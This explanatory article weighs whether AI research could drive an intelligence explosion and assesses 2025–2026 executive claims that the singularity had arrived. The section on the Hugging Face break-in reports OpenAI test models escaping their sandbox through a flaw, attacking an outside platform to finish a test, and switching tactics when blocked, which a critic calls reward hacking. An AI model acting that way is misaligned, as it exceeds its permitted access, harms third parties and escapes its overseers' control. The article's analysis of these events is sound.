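The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling takes 19% longer than the last at the bottom of that range and a third less time at the top. The range would be wider if the number of researchers, Epoch AI's measure of effort, turned out to be a poor one. The estimate in the last row is the weakest. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

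Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgement. They thought improvements made after a model's main training could up to double r, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, could plausibly double it again. That gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data came from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. The adjustments are larger than the gap between the original estimates and 1, so the conclusion that an explosion is plausible depends on them at least as much as on the data.

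Newer work has not narrowed the range much. In a forecast published later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median r of 1.2. They thought it somewhat more likely than not that automated research would compress three years of AI progress into one, but gave only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, trial-and-error learning and language models, and their ranges fall on both sides of 1. They also warned that the available measures of research effort and results were very imperfect.

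*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) divides r into two numbers, one for running AI researchers with less compute (efficiency returns) and one for making them better (capability returns). An explosion happens in this model only if both exceed 1, so efficiency returns of 1.5 could not make up for capability returns of 0.9. The model is less favourable to an explosion than Eth and Davidson's approach, in which new abilities add to r.

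### Harder ideas and duplicated work

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort has risen while research productivity has fallen in many industries, products and firms. People often cite this result against an intelligence explosion, but falling productivity alone doesn't rule one out, because the number of AI researchers would grow too. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress can speed up when more contributors work in parallel and share their results, provided that this outweighs the extra effort each advance requires. For computer chips, for example, Eth and Davidson estimate that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though they suspect this figure is somewhat too high.

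The reply is good as long as r stays where it was. However, AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, and can make each of them only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions two, removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. A fall in r from 1.2 to 0.9 would turn an explosion into a slowdown, and past averages cannot rule out such a fall.

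Some improvements have a definite limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, so its efficiency can at most double. They expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose that a training job needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI improves only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing at all, the job becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other process.

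In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers had observed that agents were contributing to frontier research but picking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a new agent's first contributions would overstate what it could do later. A more capable agent, like a taller robot, could reach higher branches. An intelligence explosion would then depend on whether agents become more capable faster than the remaining discoveries become scarcer.

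The simple calculation also ignores that a thousand researchers make less than a thousand times the progress of one, because they repeat each other's experiments and wait for each other's results. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last. If doubling the number of researchers multiplies useful output by only 1.68 instead of 2, each doubling takes 6% longer than the last, so progress slows instead of accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell argued that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after machines do all the research.

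AI researchers could avoid some of this waste, since copies of one program might share results instantly and divide tasks better than rival human teams do. Developers could also use efficiency gains to make each AI researcher think faster rather than to run more of them, which would help with work that has to happen in sequence. Even with both changes, the researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

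### Scarce computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so they need chips as well as ideas. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers who shared one laptop would spend nearly all their time waiting for it. Economists describe this with a formula that combines research labour L and computing power C. In its simplest form, with equal weights,

pace of progress = (½ Lᵖ + ½ Cᵖ)^(1/p)

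The number p describes how easily one input can replace the other, and it is negative if each depends heavily on the other. If L, C and the pace all equal 1 today, and L then grows without limit while C stays at 1, a negative p makes Lᵖ shrink toward zero. The pace can then never exceed (½)^(1/p), which is 2⁵, or 32, when p = −0.2. The LessWrong post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly puts the cap at about 30 times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

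Progress at 30 times today's pace would still deliver a decade's advances in four months. But the cap depends heavily on p, rising from 2 when p is −1 to 1,024 when p is −0.1. Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no good estimate of p.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue that whether software alone could drive an explosion depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. If it can do so easily, an explosion looks at least possible. If it cannot, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing, and an explosion would require existing software to make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could have produced one. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

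Eth and Davidson replied that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could design better experiments, catch mistakes before running them, and stop each one as soon as its result was clear.

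A reader of the LessWrong post replied that the ratio of labour to computing power has historically varied by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. The post's author found this "pretty compelling" as an objection to the simple formula, but less so if the scarce input is experiments almost as large as the biggest models. If the biggest model always takes up most of the available chips, better software improves that model but doesn't free enough chips to run a second one.

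Algorithms and scale may also be harder to separate than they are in these models. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has been faster for very large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would help only developers who kept adding chips, and software progress on fixed hardware would stall. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger systems because they expected to have them. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on larger systems.

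In practice, companies would keep buying chips. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues count this as another feedback loop. It is slower than the software loop because it requires new factories and power stations, and it depends on public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

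### Slow training runs

Developers have typically trained the most powerful models for several months. If each new generation of AI researchers takes that long to train, the cycle cannot get much shorter, whatever the value of r. This resembles the factory problem in Good's argument, except that the delay comes from running software on existing chips.

Eth and Davidson replied that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, they could use ten times as much effective computation to train the next system and still finish in a third of the time. If the first run took 60 days and each later run took a third as long as the one before, the next three would take 20, 6.7 and 2.2 days, and the whole series would fit into 90 days. Developers could also improve systems without retraining them from scratch, such as by giving them better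 instructions and tools or a short period of additional training.

On this reasoning, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent one. But the example requires a thirtyfold gain in every generation, and a developer who uses part of the gain for speed has less left for ability. Growing difficulty and slow training together could therefore stop an explosion even if neither could alone.

### Would it be an explosion of intelligence?

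The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against the idea. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides such a hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad considers, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows through recursive self-improvement.

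This sets a much higher standard than showing that r is above 1. An estimate of r for image recognition describes only how much computing power a program needs for one task. To get from that estimate to Thorstad's hypothesis, supporters must also show that efficiency gains turn into general intelligence, and that the acceleration lasts long enough to transform history before r falls.

Chalmers had anticipated the objection about intelligence. He argued that an explosion requires some capacity G that helps its owner create systems with more of G, and some capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. It does not require a single measurable quantity called "intelligence". G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning. This version of the argument avoids disputes about IQ, but it leaves open what H would include. Chalmers thought the link to G was more plausible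 for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

Benthall gave a reason to expect a weak link for at least one capacity, prediction. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Calculations cannot be more than perfectly accurate, speed depends on hardware, and a system cannot find better starting assumptions by thinking alone. The remaining option is better data, which it has to get from the world. He concluded that a machine could not improve far just by rewriting itself.

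The argument shows that limits exist, but not how near they are. Eth and Davidson saw no good reason to expect them just above the human level, because humans are presumably only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. They also expected that training the first fully automated AI researchers would take far more computing power than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. An AI that runs its own experiments also collects data, so Benthall's limit on what thinking alone can achieve applies only partly to it.

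Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term. Software, mathematics and games give quick and reliable feedback, so AI could improve rapidly there while remaining much less useful where success is hard to check. In their model, AI could then speed up the research that makes AI more efficient without speeding up the economy as much. They add that progress could spread to other areas, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way to learn new tasks from very few examples.

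### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

By 2026 there was some direct evidence of how much AI helps to build AI, most of it from the companies that sell the systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers moved from writing all their code themselves, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code is weak evidence of more progress, since an agent can produce long programs that nobody needs.

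Anthropic compared how its models and human researchers chose the next step in a research project. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months, which shows rapid adoption but not how much the tools achieved.

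In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. A higher figure doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes its tests of that model, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

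Outside measurements are more modest. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers, who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR also tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had already made training 33 times faster, and each further 1% took people roughly 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. The models could spend up to $10,000 but made only small contributions. The test was hard because they started from a version that experts had already improved dozens of times, but an intelligence explosion would also depend on finding improvements after the easy ones were gone.

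### "Not currently strong enough"

The most direct attempt to combine such evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, some at METR. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work because people use it for everything from ordinary feedback to complete automation.

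Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × g × 6.5 > 1

The first is the returns parameter. The second, g, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale. The 6.5 comes from data on how a model's score rises with the computing power used to train it, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. At that value, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

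They set r at about 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs seemed to be tripling every year. To meet the condition, g must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Four and a half points at roughly 15% each come close to doubling research output. With r at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, so that increase is just enough to maintain the pace.

To estimate the real value of g, they took Anthropic's fourfold gain at face value and assumed that AI had given engineers little or no help in February 2025. Anthropic's best public model had gained 16 points since then, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. They concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

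The fourfold figure is self-reported, and they thought it was very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey, would mean only about 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The paper lists several estimates of that rate, and the table shows the threshold each implies if research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per point |
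|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (main training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (main training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. This shows how easily the answer could change, but it isn't good evidence that a runaway has begun, because it combines the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress with a productivity figure that is probably too high, and research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold. The average since early 2025 also may not reflect a recent rise, because a model that can take over a whole task may add much more than one that only helps.

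In a research note about an earlier version of the paper, METR (2026) described the calculation as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". METR did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data would help more than another model. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on people, experiments and running AI researchers, and to run randomised trials that measure how much more research their staff complete with a more capable model.

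## 2025–2026: claims that the singularity has arrived

The heads of several AI companies began to say that the singularity was near or had already begun, while researchers were still arguing over whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *נקודת האל-חזור* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted in January 2025 that the world was near the singularity but that it was unclear on which side.

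Sam Altman's June essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that life so far was much less weird than one might expect, since people still died of disease and robots did not yet walk the streets.

Altman's evidence was mostly about what people do with AI. Scientists were already telling OpenAI that they were two or three times more productive, and he thought progress would be very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. Fortune (2025) pointed out that he was describing researchers who use AI to build better AI, not a system that improves itself unaided. Altman had acknowledged this in the essay, where he called the process "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI updating its own code autonomously. He also described two slower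 feedback loops. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might one day run the mines, trucks and factories needed to make more robots.

Altman's larva metaphor implies that the process will mature. That depends on whether the returns to research stay high enough, and he did not estimate them.

The essay also combines two ideas of the singularity that are hard to reconcile. An event horizon, in Vinge's sense, is a boundary that nobody can see beyond. But Altman forecast what lay beyond it: AI systems that find new insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027, and people who still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. His view is much closer to Kurzweil's, since he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" along one smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind from every point on it.

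In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same observation about exponential curves but treats it as a reason for caution. If the curve looks impossibly steep from every point on it, the feeling of being at a critical moment is not evidence that the moment is special.

### From "foothills" to "in the singularity"

David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that AI coding tools had let him finish more projects in one holiday than in the previous ten years. In January 2026, Elon Musk replied that 2026 was the year of the singularity, his first such claim that year.

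On 19 May, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended more than two hours of product announcements at Google's developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He explained the remark a few hours later in an interview for Albergotti (2026), *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. He and his colleagues had debated the ending, and he wanted to be honest about what he thought. For him, the singularity "means the era that we're in". He felt this era was beginning in 2026 because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, were starting to work and AI was speeding up some areas of science and mathematics.

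Hassabis's line on stage about foothills suggested that the singularity was still ahead, but his explanation suggested that it had started. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes a more careful version from a later talk, in which he expected people to realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills.

Press accounts disagree about the order of Musk's and Altman's statements in July. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* places a post by Musk a few weeks before Altman's remark, while Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, writes that Musk endorsed Altman's framing at around the same time. Shivam reproduces Musk's post, which reads "We are in the Singularity" and is dated 22 July. Altman's remark came out on 25 July in Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless*. Musk therefore posted three days before the interview appeared, so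 he could not have been endorsing it. Altman may still have spoken first, since podcast hosts often record interviews well before releasing them.

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said in the episode. "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues used to discuss it over lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News presented this as a claim that AI can now improve itself. However, he doesn't mention self-improvement in any of the quoted remarks, and his essay had explicitly stopped short of claiming it, so he more likely meant the gradual change he had described in 2025.

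### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July statements attracted so much attention partly because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post that included this incident among recent AI advances.

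OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced their safety guardrails. The models found an unknown flaw, escaped from the sandbox (a closed testing environment) and reached the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold material that would help them complete the test. Shivam reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over several days and found that the models changed tactics whenever something blocked them.

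James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman and that the break-in showed AI had already "slipped from our control". The break-in recalls Vinge's warning that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined, but OpenAI's models got out through a software vulnerability rather than by outwitting the people confining them, as Vinge had imagined.

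Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that OpenAI had not properly sandboxed the test and that the incident was no evidence of superintelligence. He said such precautions are routine. He and his colleagues had designed a system that lets Britain's National Health Service work on confidential data behind two firewalls, and the country's financial regulator has run trading algorithms in a sandbox for years.

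Crowcroft is probably right that a better enclosure would have contained the models. That makes the incident poor evidence that people can no longer control AI, especially since OpenAI could still shut the models down. But it may still be evidence of greater capability, because a less capable system would have been less likely to find the flaw or to persist through thousands of steps.

Other critics focused on goals. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Fortune that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself, which "didn't happen at all". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the break-in reward hacking, in which a system pursues the score it was given in a way its designers didn't intend. These are good replies to anyone who thought the models had developed goals of their own, but none of the three main meanings of "singularity"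 requires that. Good's intelligence explosion, for example, could begin with a machine that builds a better machine on its owners' instructions.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, make the more relevant point that the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing from the attack. The incident therefore involved no self-improvement, whatever it shows about control.

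### What the critics objected to

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "singularity". Hassabis had offered a definition, but it is so broad that hardly anything could count against it. Marcus tried several possible meanings and argued that people can still switch AI off, that they have not merged with computers as Kurzweil predicted, and that no age of abundance has begun.

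He thought the claim was "laughable" by Good's definition, which requires a machine far beyond any human. He tested it against ten tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten. He also mentioned companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and were now quietly rehiring. The rehiring is weaker evidence, because research inside AI companies could be accelerating while other employers still need more people.

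Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been reached. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's remark a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If Altman meant in July that an intelligence explosion was under way, he contradicted that forecast, because someone who expects AI to do part of the research in twenty months can hardly think it has already taken the research over.

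Bostrom was more sympathetic. He compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where a traveller who crosses the event horizon notices no change. This comparison gives Altman's claim little support, because if nobody can tell from the inside when the crossing happens, Altman cannot know that it has happened. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems but thought they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills as they work. He said using one was like working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

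Riemer and Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, explained that training fixes the billions of internal values that determine how a language model responds, and that using the model does not change them. Building a better model requires another training run, with new data that people have selected and tens of thousands of specialised chips. AI can write code or generate data for that run, but people start and direct it.

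The fixed values don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because Good's machine designs a successor and need not change itself. Continual learning would probably make an AI a much better researcher, but a series of models that learned nothing after training could still produce an explosion if each one built the next. The better objection to the claim that the singularity has arrived is that people still direct the work.

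Riemer and Peter also rejected the idea that machines could "surpass" human intelligence, because there is no single scale that measures both. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do. Such uneven results are a good reason to deny that superintelligence has arrived. The idea of superintelligence is still meaningful, though, because one can compare a machine with the best people task by task.

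Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, had effectively been achieved. But he also dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious machines as speculative and "made up". These views are consistent, since a machine might match people at everything without setting off runaway self-improvement. Consciousness is a separate question, though, and doubting that machines can have it is no reason to reject faster progress or self-improvement.

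### Musk's claim in November

Musk went further in the autumn. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI, Claude. Many mathematicians considered this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers the most important open question in their subject. Two days later, Musk replied to a joke about the announcement with "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He did not say which model he meant.

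Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematics step by step. On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library, certified it as correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long and that nobody yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, had not decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work.

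Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen said this back-and-forth showed AI working "more like a tool".

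Even if Claude had done everything alone, the proof would show superhuman ability in only one field, which falls short of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk that nobody had yet built a car that could drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun's comparison is partly about how little practice a person needs to learn something new. That is a matter of intelligence, so the comparison is relevant even if a defender of Musk discounts driving itself as partly a physical skill.

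LeCun's more general objection is that large language models are "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", as quoted in Hoque's *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*. The Riemann proof does not settle whether he is right, but it shows that systems built around such models can get much further in mathematics than many experts expected.

### Three meanings, three tests

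Because the speakers explained so little, the fairest test is to take each meaning in turn and ask what would make it true.

| Meaning | Statement that fits it best | What one would have to observe | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Hassabis's "foothills"; Altman's July remark, read with his essay | Steep, sustained improvement across technology as a whole | Very fast progress in AI, especially in software and mathematics; much less in robots and driving |
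| Prediction horizon | Musk's July post, as Live Science interprets it | Informed forecasts that become no better than guesses | Some big surprises, but also forecasts that came true |
| Intelligence explosion | Musk's claim in November | AI far beyond people that builds its own successors, with gains that do not fade | AI that does a growing part of AI research under human direction |

The statements have the most support in the first row. METR measures the longest tasks that an AI agent can complete at least half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Shivam reports METR's estimates as about four minutes for a leading model of March 2024 and roughly twelve hours by early 2026, a 180-fold increase in about two years. The time between Anthropic's major models also fell from 444 days to about 60, but this is weak evidence because companies choose their version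 numbers partly for marketing.

The evidence for this reading is about AI, while Kurzweil's claim covers technology in general, and he expects the singularity itself only in 2045. A smooth exponential curve also has no point that marks the singularity's arrival. Altman and Hassabis have good support if they mean that AI is improving very fast and will change a great deal, but Marcus would agree with most of that. He called Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word.

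The evidence for a prediction horizon is mixed. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he "did not see this coming at all". But there had been some warning. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had improved an older result related to the hypothesis, and in September OpenAI announced an AI solution to another famous problem, about fluid flow. Altman's 2025 forecast that AI would probably find new insights in 2026 also held up well, which counts against the view that he was already past a point where forecasting fails.

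A correct proof that nobody fully understands fits Vinge's milder 1998 claim that progress would become harder to understand. The difficulty may be temporary. Conrey expects mathematicians to find simpler proofs, and the Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that understanding this one will take time.

The claims are weakest when they say that an intelligence explosion has begun. In one Anthropic experiment on an open-ended problem in AI safety, Claude agents closed 97% of the available performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic said that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Economists who tried to measure the feedback loops did not find them strong enough to sustain an acceleration. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to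 prepare ways of slowing development if automated research began to compound too fast for institutions to keep up. They evidently considered an explosion a serious possibility that had not yet happened.

The claims could become true later without having been true in 2026. Vinge's predicted range runs until 2030, and a machine that took over AI research next year would not strengthen the evidence Musk gave in July.

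### Who benefits from the word

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all lead companies that develop AI, and customers and investors pay more for a technology they believe is about to transform the world. Crowcroft accused Musk and the AI companies of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Altman also called other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" on the podcast, so describing a pleasant singularity helped to distinguish OpenAI from its rivals. Riemer and Peter saw another advantage for OpenAI in describing an agent as "going rogue", because this puts the blame on the technology for what they considered the company's own security failure.

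Critics have interests too. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that pursues a different route to machine intelligence. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and he benefits if investors believe language models have no future. Marcus has publicly bet that AI will fall short. Riemer and Peter conclude that people need more education about AI, and their university offers custom courses to organisations.

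These motives do not make any of them wrong. Whether a car can drive itself everywhere does not depend on what LeCun is selling, and the Riemann proof would be just as correct if Alpöge had published it to help Anthropic's share price. But motives are a reason to look for independent evidence and to give extra weight to remarks that go against the speaker's interests. Altman's timetable for 2028 deserves that weight because it undercuts the grander reading of his own words.

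Commercial interest also doesn't explain Musk's November post well. He owns an AI company, but he was celebrating a result from Anthropic, a competitor that had gone public only days before. His forecasting record is a better reason for doubt, since Marcus notes that he had also promised AGI by 2025.
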